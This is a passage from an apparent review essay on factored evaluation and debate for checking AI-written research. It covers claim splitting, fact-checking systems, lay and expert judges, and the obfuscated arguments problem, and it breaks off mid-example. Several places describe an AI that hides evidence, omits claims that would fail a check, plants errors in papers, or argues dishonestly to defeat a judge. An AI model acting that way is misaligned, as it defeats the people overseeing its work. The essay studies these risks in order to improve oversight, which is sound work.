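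A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. The two work better together. In claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable. People could then check the numbers on which the methods disagree. Two members of the research team agreed on the label for 94% of 48 numbers, working mostly from the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries, though they could open other files. This suggests that a little context is often enough for this type of claim, if the right entries have already been found.

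The judge for step (a) in the running example therefore needs more than the two scores alone. If the extract says only "accuracy: 71.5", the judge can confirm that the number exists but cannot tell which model produced it. The extract should also name the model, the test set and the run.

How closely the numbers must match also matters. ScientistOne attaches a line of the experimental log to each number as it writes, then accepts the number if the two agree within 5%. Of 639 numbers, 627 passed. But this tolerance is larger than the entire gain in the example. If the log showed a score of 70.0 for the model trained with M, the same as the baseline, the reported 71.5 would still pass because it is only 2.1% higher.

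### Checking everything a paper states

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to check all of a paper's claims instead of one type. A language model reads the paper and lists every explicit claim that someone could verify separately. It splits a statement if the parts need different evidence or could get different verdicts. The system also confirms that the source text for each claim appears in the paper.

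FactReview then uses separate AI agents to check the claims against related literature, derivations, code and experimental design. For some claims, another agent runs the paper's code. This agent is allowed to repair the set-up but not the experiment, and a result counts only if the dataset, metric and model match those in the claim. FactReview labels each claim Supported, Flawed (the evidence shows an error), Questioned (a specific doubt remains that the authors might resolve) or Unverified (too little evidence to judge).

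Yue and colleagues made complete lists for 60 papers, with 7,300 claims in total, or about 122 per paper. Even the human annotators who prepared the correct answers labelled 1,900 of the claims, about 26%, Unverified. A complete list will therefore include many claims that nobody can settle from the available material, and any rule for combining verdicts has to cover them.

Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers, 52 of them AI-generated, using three main measures:

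- The false support rate is the share of flawed or questioned claims that the system labels Supported.
- Coverage is the share of supported claims that the system labels Supported.
- Issue recall is the share of flawed or questioned claims that the system labels Flawed or Questioned.

| System | False support rate | Coverage | Issue recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to a language model | 29.6% | 76.8% | 43.7% |
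| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 15.3% | 81.7% | 70.6% |
| FactReview | 6.8% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

FactReview makes far fewer dangerous errors than the others, though its coverage is slightly lower than Codex's. On the AI-generated papers, its false support rate was slightly higher, at 8.4%, but still below Codex's 18.9%. Coverage of 77.6% is still low for a large tree, because wrongly withheld labels add up under the weakest-link rule.

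One experiment supports a basic idea of factored evaluation, that a fixed rule should combine the separate judgements. In FactReview, a language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and a simple program then applies rules to choose the label. When Yue and colleagues had a language model choose the label instead, using the same evidence and the complete rules, the false support rate rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. The model apparently overlooked problems more often than the program did.

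Running the code helped with only a few papers. Of the 300 papers, 28 had code repositories. The system could set up 19 of these, complete an experiment for 14, and obtain evidence that matched a claim for 8. The main obstacles were missing data and broken software environments. When running the code worked, it could settle a claim. One paper claimed that users could control the look of a generated city with text instructions. FactReview ran the code with "university campus" and then with "industrial district", and found that the program passed the same descriptions to the renderer both times. Almost anyone could understand this result, but getting it required a working copy of the software.

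Yue and colleagues also ran a study with ten master's and PhD students who had reviewing experience, using 36 papers. Working alone, the students found 5.6 issues per paper in 96 minutes. With a report from FactReview they found 9.4 in 25 minutes, and with a report from Codex they found 7.1 in 34 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours FactReview, because the annotators built the reference lists by correcting and extending claims that FactReview's own software had extracted. Based on the paper's counts, the 60 fully listed papers, from which the 36 came, had at least 22 flawed or questioned claims each on average, so the students probably still missed more than half with FactReview's help. The students also had research training, so the study gives little evidence about what people without it could do with such a report.

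### What splitting does to a claim

Automated fact-checking researchers have been splitting claims into parts for several years, with mixed results. The argument for splitting is that a false part of a complex claim can go unnoticed. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that a model judging a three-part claim as a whole may accept it because the evidence strongly supports two parts, even though it contradicts the third. Judging each part separately exposes the false one. The system rejects the whole claim if any part is false and withholds judgement if any part is uncertain, which is close to the weakest-link rule.

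In many tests, however, splitting has not improved accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed effects for smaller fact-checkers, at two to four times the cost. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the model doing the checking.

Much of the difference may depend on whether each part has its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 399 complex rumours from Twitter, split into 1,169 subclaims. People had marked the news passages relevant to each subclaim. The table gives the macro-F1 score of a language model that judged the rumours under several conditions. Macro-F1 averages performance on true and false claims, and a perfect score is 1.

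| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 0.56 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.63 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.55 |
| Subclaims with the model's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.43 |
| Subclaims with the model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.60 |

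Splitting clearly helped only when the model was given correct true-or-false labels for the subclaims and the matching evidence for each. When it relied on its own labels and the evidence was not matched, splitting made the results much worse. On a larger set of claims from many fields, without matched evidence, splitting lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69. A judge in factored evaluation is supposed to supply the labels, but another person or system has to match each claim with the right evidence, which is much of the difficult work.

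It may also help to let judges abstain by labelling a subclaim "unverified". Akhter and colleagues tried a second model that was worse at labelling subclaims but used this label for 35% of them, compared with 16% for the main model. With matched evidence, its labels led to nearly the same final score (0.58), though results varied a lot between runs. They conclude that abstaining does less damage than a confident mistake.

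The size of the pieces also matters. If they are too large, the original problem remains. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its model sometimes left a multi-part statement whole, and the checker then accepted it on partial evidence. Pieces can also be too small. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a study of claims about quantities, splitting improved results considerably overall, but some claims got the wrong verdict because the software had split them too finely. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims lowered accuracy, mainly because some sub-questions were about side issues and misled the model.

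Small claims can also lose context. Suppose a paper reports that M improved accuracy by 1.5 points for the smallest of three models. If the list includes only "M improved accuracy by 1.5 points", a judge will find the evidence for it and accept a claim broader than the original. *VeriFact* (2025) points out that earlier methods work for simple texts such as biographies, but produce incomplete facts or miss facts when the meaning depends on several sentences. One remedy, which *DnDScore* (2024) uses, is to have a language model identify what is ambiguous in a claim and then add the missing context. This makes each claim longer, and it works only if the model detects the ambiguity.

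Splitting a text into separate claims can lose meaning that depends on their arrangement. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a language model rewrite accurate summaries of books and television episodes so that the events came in a different order. Every event was still true, but the new order suggested false causes. A method that checked each fact separately ranked an accurate summary above a misleading one only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The same language model, GPT-4o mini, managed 64% when it judged the whole text. That is also poor, and newer models would probably do better, but checking the facts separately had removed the only clue, the order of events. Zheng and colleagues improved on the separate checks by also checking that order, so a relation between facts can sometimes go on the list as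 its own claim, provided someone thinks to include it.

### Who writes the list

Whoever produced a result, human or AI, is the obvious choice to write the claim tree because they know where the evidence is, but they may leave out a claim that would fail. Suppose the laboratory tried 50 settings for method M and only one for the baseline. Subclaims (a) to (d) could all be true, and the root claim would still be unsupported, since the extra tuning could explain the gain. The tree needs another subclaim, that both models received the same amount of tuning. A judge could not tell from the other four that this one is missing.

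Scores based on checking listed claims can even reward leaving claims out. *FActScore* (2023), which introduced a widely used way of splitting texts into single facts, measures the share of stated facts that are supported, and acknowledges that a model can score higher by stating fewer facts. The weakest-link rule creates the same incentive, because every additional claim adds another chance of rejection. An AI system trained to pass such a check could learn to write trees with fewer claims.

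The audits above are not designed to find every omission, so a paper can pass a check on each of its numbers and still lack its most important experiment. FactReview lists only what a paper states, although its check on experimental design covers whether comparisons are fair and whether each conclusion has an experiment behind it. Removing that check nearly doubles the false support rate, from 6.8% to 12.7%. ScientistOne's papers had traceable scores and real references, yet an automated reviewer accepted only 6 of the 15. The reviewer's most frequent criticisms across all five systems included missing comparisons with published methods.

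A standard checklist can expose claims that a paper would otherwise omit. If every tree must state how much tuning each model received, an author who would have left this out has to either admit that the tuning was unequal or make a false statement that someone can check. The same would apply to the number of training runs. But the checklist has to suit the paper. Yue and colleagues compared three versions on the 60 papers with complete lists. Asking the same questions of every paper gave an issue recall of 70.4%. Choosing questions to fit the paper's claims raised this to 77.0%. Adding more questions about secondary claims raised it only to 78.3%, while coverage fell from 78.1% to 76.6% and the false support rate rose slightly.

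Experts could write the list instead. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) did something like this for legal questions. Lawyers wrote a model answer to each of 224 questions, including the information that any good answer must contain. A language model turned these answers into 979 criteria, and experts had to change only 12% of them and add 2%. Such a list makes it easy to see what an answer has left out. However, writing the model answers was the hard part, and nobody has a model answer for new research.

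PaperBench, a benchmark that asks AI agents to replicate published machine learning papers, has a similar advantage. It grades the agents against a rubric written by people (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *SoundnessBench*), who could start from a finished paper and ask what a successful replication would have to include. Ho and colleagues note that PaperBench does not assess whether the research was sound. An agent could satisfy such a rubric by faithfully repeating a badly designed experiment. PaperBench therefore shows that people can write trees for machine learning work, but not that they can list everything a new conclusion needs.

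A separate AI model could draft the missing claims, but models have been poor at noticing weak research designs. Ho and colleagues gave 12 models the hypotheses and planned experiments from papers submitted to ICLR, without the results. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals that reviewers had considered unsound. The reviewers had seen the full papers, which may have revealed problems that the proposals did not. On a smaller set, where experts judged only the proposals, the models still approved 65% of the unsound ones. Stricter instructions cut approvals of unsound proposals to 20%, but the models then recognised only 36% of the sound ones. Newer models may do better than those tested, the latest of which included GPT-5.4. Still, a model that approves most flawed designs is unlikely to write the claim that would expose the flaw.

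### Which claims split cleanly

Numerical claims are easy to separate if the author records the model, data and run behind each number, and a judge can then check them with very little context. Checking that a cited paper exists is even simpler, and software can do it in most cases. A judge could often tell whether the paper supports the citing sentence by reading the right passage, but someone has to find that passage and keep the conditions that apply to it.

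Some methodological claims are harder to separate than others. Subclaim (d) is easy because it concerns a short piece of code. Subclaim (b), that both models used the same training data, is harder because it can depend on a settings file, a script that filters the data, and the order in which they run. Meng and colleagues compared whole method sections with whole programs, which avoids this problem but gives up the small questions that non-experts need. For longer programs, the tree may have to include a claim about each place where the data could change.

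Conclusions are the hardest part of a paper to split into checkable claims. To assess whether (a) to (d) support the root claim, a judge must know what else could explain the result, and the list does not include that information. The judge for the root step therefore needs at least a second list, written by someone other than the author, of the claims that this kind of conclusion normally requires. A careful non-expert could probably compare the two lists, but writing the second takes someone who knows how such experiments go wrong.

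## How well non-experts judge a single claim

Once someone who knows the field has listed the claims and matched each with its evidence, factored evaluation depends on whether a non-expert reviewer can correctly judge a single claim against that evidence. Studies of lay readers, and of experts doing similar work, suggest that this depends mostly on what the reviewer must do to answer the question.

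### Matching, comprehension and judgement

A matching question asks whether a specific item appears in a given place. A comprehension question asks whether a passage or a piece of code supports a sentence. A judgement question asks how much a piece of evidence matters for a conclusion. All three occur in the running example about training method M.

| Kind of question | Example | What the judge needs to know |
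|---|---|---|
| Matching | Does the log of the run with method M give a test score of 71.5? | How to read the labels in the log |
| Comprehension | Does this paragraph from an earlier paper support the sentence "Earlier work found that M reduces errors"? | What the technical terms mean, and which conditions limit the finding |
| Judgement | Is a test made of school exercises relevant to whether M helps a model check research proofs? | How such models usually behave, and how well similar tests have predicted performance elsewhere |

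A glossary could give non-expert reviewers most of what they need to answer a comprehension question. It would help much less with a judgement question, which requires experience of how similar experiments turned out.

Some steps are harder to classify. Checking subclaim (c), that the test set does not overlap the training data, starts as matching. But if the search finds a training problem that differs from a test problem only in its numbers, the judge must decide whether training on it would help a model solve the test problem, which is a judgement question.

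### Lay readers of psychology papers

In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) asked the same readers all three kinds of question. They recruited 405 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each of 89 psychology papers, about 50 of these people read the abstract and the description of one experiment, without its results. Other researchers had already repeated all 89 studies, so Wang and colleagues knew which findings had held up.

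The readers did very well at matching. In 91.7% of 4,458 responses, they correctly stated how many participants the experiment had, and the majority answer was right for 87 of the 89 papers.

The readers also seem to have understood the papers reasonably well. When asked to pick the sentence in the abstract that best stated the main finding, about 26 of the 50 readers chose the most popular sentence and about 15 chose the next most popular. If they had chosen at random, each of these would have received about seven votes. There was no answer key, so this measures agreement rather than accuracy, but readers who had understood nothing would be unlikely to agree this much.

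For the judgement question, readers estimated how likely the finding was to appear again if someone repeated the experiment. Their answers were almost useless. The average prediction was above 50% for every paper, but only 36 of the 89 findings had replicated, so treating the averages as verdicts gave an accuracy of 40%. The averages did not rank the papers usefully either. Readers were more optimistic about papers they found easy to understand. Those who said the main finding was very clear gave it a 74% chance on average, but only 32% of the findings they rated this way had replicated. Those who said they had no idea what the study was about gave the finding a 61% chance on average, and 52% of the findings they rated this way had replicated.

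This result is worrying for factored evaluation because AI systems are good at writing clearly. A well-written subclaim may be easier to understand and easier to believe, whether or not it is true. Pooling the answers of 50 readers did not help, because nearly all of them were biased in the same direction.

Lay readers did somewhat better in an earlier study. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict which of 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. According to Wang and colleagues, this information was a Bayes factor, a measure of how much the data favour one hypothesis over another, with an explanation in words.

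Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Experts had written short, plain descriptions of the 27 findings, and more than half of the participants were first-year university students. The findings were also probably easier to predict, because about 52% of them had replicated and the usual optimism therefore caused fewer errors. Researchers who made predictions for the 89 papers in the harder set were right only 58% of the time, so the lay readers' poor results partly reflect the difficulty of the question.

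The gain from 59% to 67% still suggests a practical improvement. In the running example, a sentence on how much scores usually vary between identical training runs would probably help the root step's judge a great deal. But someone has to know that this is the relevant fact, measure it and report it honestly.

### A decomposed review in medicine

Medical researchers already use a review method that resembles factored evaluation. RoB 2 is a tool for assessing whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its results. It comes from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, and covers five areas, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and what happened to missing data. In each area a rater answers small "signalling questions" about the trial. Cochrane's *Risk of Bias 2 CRG Starter Pack* lists the possible answers as yes, probably yes,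 probably no, no and no information. An algorithm then suggests a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

Unlike in factored evaluation, a single RoB 2 rater reads the trial report and answers all the questions. RoB 2 raters therefore have more context than Ought's judges had, and usually more training. If they cannot agree, non-experts with less context would probably struggle too.

Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four raters independently apply the tool to 70 trials. According to an early report on the same study, *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, the raters had medium to high expertise and did no practice round together. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they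 would by chance.

Agreement on the overall rating was very low, at 0.16. It was highest, at 0.45, for how the trial assigned patients to treatments. It was 0.30 for selective reporting of results and 0.22 for missing data. It was lowest, at 0.04, for departures from the planned treatment in trials that measured the effect of being assigned to it. Raters have to decide which departures matter, but they can often find the assignment method stated in the report.

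Agreement varied similarly across questions in an older version of the tool. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compares different review teams' ratings of the same 74 physical therapy trials. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 on whether the trial concealed the assignments in advance and 0.69 on whether it generated them randomly. It was 0.37 on incomplete outcome data and −0.04 on whether participants and staff knew who received which treatment. The last figure may be misleading, because kappa can be close to zero when nearly every trial gets the same answer. Even excluding that figure, the teams agreed much more on the questions that look most like matching.

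Kappa measures agreement, and raters who agree can still all be wrong. But when four raters disagree about a trial, either at least some of them are mistaken or the question is unclear. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues found both problems. The main difficulties included poor knowledge of the medical subject, unfamiliar terms and the wording of the signalling questions.

General guidance does not seem to be enough. In *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials*, the Cochrane editors Moore, Higgins and Dwan report that over 19 months, despite detailed guidance and webinars, they often saw people use RoB 2 in ways its developers had not intended.

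More specific instructions may work better. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, tested this during a review of cannabis-based treatments for multiple sclerosis. Four raters first assessed five trials, and their overall agreement was −0.15, slightly worse than chance. The team then wrote instructions on how to answer each signalling question for this disease and treatment. Afterwards, agreement was 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other 11, and the average time per trial fell from 169 minutes to 41. The raters' added experience may explain part of the improvement.

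The practice round and writing the instructions took about 40 hours. That is a lot for a review of 16 trials, but it would be reasonable if the same instructions could be used for many AI-written papers on similar questions. Instructions for subclaim (b), for example, could list every place where two training runs might get different data. A new type of experiment would need new instructions.

### Experts checking AI-written reports

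Specialists can judge claims badly even in their own fields. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students to check reports that AI agents had written by searching and summarising research literature. The students worked in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering, and each had published in the relevant area. They proposed the research questions and chose the reports they felt most confident about checking.

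The claims included 143 hidden test claims whose correct labels Huang and colleagues already knew. They had altered 120 of these to introduce an error, such as a citation to the wrong source, a reversed cause and effect, or a finding stated too broadly. The other 23 were true and clearly supported. The students labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so by the paper's figures they accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. Marking every hidden claim as unsupported would have scored 84%.

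Huang and colleagues then let AI agents challenge the labels. An agent that disagreed with a student's label had to give its own verdict and the evidence for it. The student compared the two cases and changed the label only if the agent's case was stronger. The students knew that both they and the agents could be wrong. Over three rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

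The results of the first round show where the improvement came from:

| Before the challenge | Share of hidden claims | What the students did |
|---|---|---|
| Student wrong, agent right | 28.0% | Corrected about four-fifths of their labels |
| Student right, agent wrong | 16.1% | Kept about five-sixths of their labels |
| Both right | 44.8% | Kept all their labels |
| Both wrong | 11.2% | Corrected none |

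The students were good at choosing between two explained answers, but they found no errors that both they and the agent had initially missed. Nie and colleagues similarly found that an AI judge is much better at assessing one proposed error than a whole solution. These results suggest that a judge in factored evaluation should see a specific objection to a claim whenever someone can supply one.

Non-experts may benefit less from the agents than the students did. The students rejected most of the agents' wrong answers, presumably because they knew the subject, and a lay reviewer might have accepted more of them. The students also looked at the same claims several times, so the extra attention may explain some of the improvement. Most of the hidden claims contained errors, so an agent that objected readily would have helped more than it would on an ordinary report.

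In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues also noticed that expertise can be narrow. A PhD student who worked on training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was slower and less accurate on a report about models that look up documents, even though both topics concern language models. Adding a second reviewer from a neighbouring field often helped little, because the second reviewer tended to defer to the first. Judges in factored evaluation should therefore probably answer before seeing anyone else's opinion.

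Part of the students' difficulty came from having to search the literature, which could take hours for a single claim. In factored evaluation, whoever assembles the evidence does that search. A judge who receives the right passage has an easier task than the students did, but has to trust that nobody left out a passage that contradicts it.

### Judges who hear both sides

Debate extends the idea of a challenge by having two advisers argue for opposite answers. Its theory is about finding a flaw in a long argument, but experiments with people also show how well a lay judge chooses between two explained positions.

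Early results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Some also saw short quotations supporting each answer, and others saw the quotations with a written argument for each answer. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), also found no benefit and warned that debate could make judges less accurate if they had no strong reason to abstain when unsure.

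Longer debates worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which used similar stories but did not let the judge read them. Two human debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could reveal short, verified quotations. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Most participants were experienced student debaters, which probably helped. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser.

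In the human debates, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or quotation in 46% of the judges' mistakes. In a third of the mistakes, the judge had stopped too early. With a single adviser, the most common problem was that the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence, which accounted for 52% of the mistakes. More skilful advisers would presumably be better at hiding evidence.

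Later studies used AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had 30 people judge debates about stories they could not read, and the debates helped them. Like the judges in Ought's experiments, these people mainly lacked access to a text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead asked about COVID-19, on which many people already had strong opinions. When a single adviser disagreed with judges who held mainstream scientific views, those judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Debate helped these judges more than it helped sceptical ones.

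The most relevant study for lay reviewers is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). They analysed 507 human judgements, one per participant, across five experiments. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

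Carro and colleagues had some participants choose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and then choose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. The researchers also tested whether the benefit carried over to a different question on the same topic, and whether groups did better than individuals.

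| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then a group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |

Only the improvements for a single judge and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant. The groups had already reached 63.0% after reading the debate, and discussion did not improve on that. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from individual judges' answers rather than running a separate experiment.

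These gains are encouraging but small in absolute terms. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged a debate alone, so the 95% confidence interval around their 57.6% accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing between two options. This group also happened to start well below 50%, which left it more room to improve than the group with a single adviser had. The two groups finished about nine points apart, a difference that chance could easily produce.

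Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with at least 85% confidence, which were only about a quarter of the total. A reviewing system could accept confident answers and send the rest to more judges or to an expert. However, a quarter of the confident answers would still be wrong, which is too many for a rule that depends on every step being judged correctly.

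Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this drop may be due to chance. Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no reliable difference. Current models are stronger than these, but the results are a reason to test an AI judge before it replaces a person.

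Participants in this study read a whole exchange about one question, so it provides evidence about lay judgement but does not directly test whether splitting an argument among several judges works. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves without having specialists verify them, and they note that the questions needed little multi-step reasoning.

### When the parts still need judgement

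Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting a difficult research question will leave some parts that are still difficult. Their example is assessing whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. One part might be judging how relevant an experiment on a specially trained model is to the system that a company wants to release. Dividing the assessment makes this question easier to see, but someone still has to answer it, and experts may disagree. Existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each part.

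They think splitting is still useful as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. It is not yet known whether research tasks meet this condition. The condition is reasonable but not sufficient if a weakest-link rule combines the answers. Suppose half of a set of papers are sound, and each unsound paper has one bad step. Suppose also that a non-expert who reads a whole paper gives the right verdict 70% of the time, and that judges are right about 90% of single steps, independently of one another.

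| Steps per paper | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers rejected | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 93% | 76% |
| 20 | 12% | 99% | 55% |

A step is easier to judge than a paper in both rows, but splitting a paper into steps improves on 70% only for the shorter list. Adding more judges per step would help if their mistakes were independent, but much less if the judges shared a misconception, as Wang and colleagues' readers did about replication.

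Bowkis and colleagues say an organisation could improve its judges by selecting and training them, having AI systems point out the important decisions in a piece of work, or using structured discussion. They expect these measures to be insufficient for the hardest questions, so they also want to test methods of splitting the work into smaller claims.

They propose running these tests on tasks that a specialist can judge easily but a non-expert cannot. Researchers could then use the specialist's answers as the answer key and measure how much each method helps the non-experts. Another proposal is to give non-experts a research problem that specialists solved too recently for the AI system to have learned the solution, and to vary how people and AI agents work together. In a third, one team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them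 with AI assistance.

Bowkis and colleagues have alignment research in mind, but the same designs would suit machine learning papers in general. The study of FactReview described earlier is fairly close to these designs, but its participants had research training, and it did not measure how accurately they judged single claims.

A direct test of splitting could use results like the one about method M. Some non-experts would read the whole paper and judge the root claim, while others would each judge one step. Researchers who run such experiments would provide the correct answers. Splitting would probably help least with the root step, because judging it takes the same knowledge of the field whether or not the judge has read the rest of the paper.

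## Finding one bad step in a large argument

Even with a complete list of claims and good judges, factored evaluation can fail because there are too many steps. The complete lists made for FactReview contained about 122 claims per paper, and a result with its code and data could have far more. Someone has to find a bad step among them with a reasonable amount of effort, without rejecting most of the sound papers. Adding judges helps up to a point, but then they need help choosing what to check. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely when that help is reliable.

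### How errors add up

Under the weakest-link rule, judges who wrongly reject 5% of sound steps accept about 8% of true 50-step results. Reducing that error rate to 1% raises acceptance to about 61%. At 1,000 steps, however, the better judges would accept only about one true result in 23,000.

Assigning several judges to each step can fix much of this if their mistakes are independent. The table assumes that each judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps and that the majority decides.

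| Judges per step | True 50-step results accepted | True 1,000-step results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | Almost none |
| 3 | 70% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 94% | 31% |
| 7 | 99% | 82% |

The last figure requires 7,000 judgments for a single paper. A reviewer could avoid most of them by calling in more judges only when the first one rejects a step, but then a bad step would get through whenever the first judge mistakenly accepted it.

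Adding more judges doesn't fix a mistake that most of them make. Suppose 1% of sound steps are worded in a way that leads most careful people to reject them. About 39% of true 50-step results would then fail, however many judges vote. Voting can even make things worse when a bad step looks right. If each judge has a 40% chance of noticing the flaw, a majority of seven catches it only 29% of the time. Letting any one of the seven veto the step would raise this to 97%, but it would also reject 30% of sound steps.

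Nie and colleagues ran into both limits when they used AI to judge mathematical solutions. They allowed the judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. It rejected about 40% of invalid competition solutions whether it voted 16 or 64 times on each. When one vote out of 16 was enough to reject a solution, the judge rejected more than 5% of valid solutions in most of their tests.

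Checking a random sample of steps saves money but can easily miss a rare flaw. If one step in 1,000 is bad, 50 random checks have only a 5% chance of finding it, even if the judges never make mistakes. If 20 steps are bad, 50 checks have about a 64% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance requires 950 checks when there is one bad step and about 140 when there are 20. Random checks therefore suit arguments that stay sound unless many steps fail, but not those that follow the weakest-link rule, where one bad step is enough to make the whole argument fail.

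### Letting an opponent choose the step

A knowledgeable opponent could find the bad step much more often than chance and point the judge to it. This is the idea behind debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose an AI called Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and a second AI, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after ten rounds the two disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether that one number is prime, instead of checking more than a thousand numbers.

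Irving and colleagues proved that in this kind of debate, a judge who can only do quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees a proposed solution without an opponent can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose correct solutions are quick to check. Researchers generally believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

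The proof, which Irving and colleagues called an analogy, assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. In theory the judge can look at just a few statements at a time, much as in factored evaluation, but Irving and colleagues suspected that people would make more mistakes this way.

Debate can also turn a specialist's question into a simple one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that has written a large change to a program. A critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The coding AI traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a line that calls a software library. The coding AI quotes the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one installed. A person can settle this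 by checking the installed version, without understanding the rest of the code.

Whoever chooses which step to examine also decides what the judge learns. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can argue for the right verdict using only accurate claims and still be selective about which ones to present.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a later protocol that works without unlimited computing power. One AI writes out every step in a form that people can check, the other points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest AI needs little more computing power than the original task did. However, the full argument may be far longer than the AI's own reasoning, because an AI can have learned shortcuts that people can't follow. Stating the argument in large steps and expanding only the one that the opponent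 disputes would take less work, but this works only if the opponent knows which step to dispute.

### Errors that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano found several ways debaters could cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules for AI debaters let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to.

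In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater could often present a long argument that both sides knew to be wrong, with the error confined to a few steps that neither side could identify. The honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong. The researchers who named this problem had no fix for it.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it is a product of smaller primes, but nobody is known to have found them. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, citing one of the tests and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

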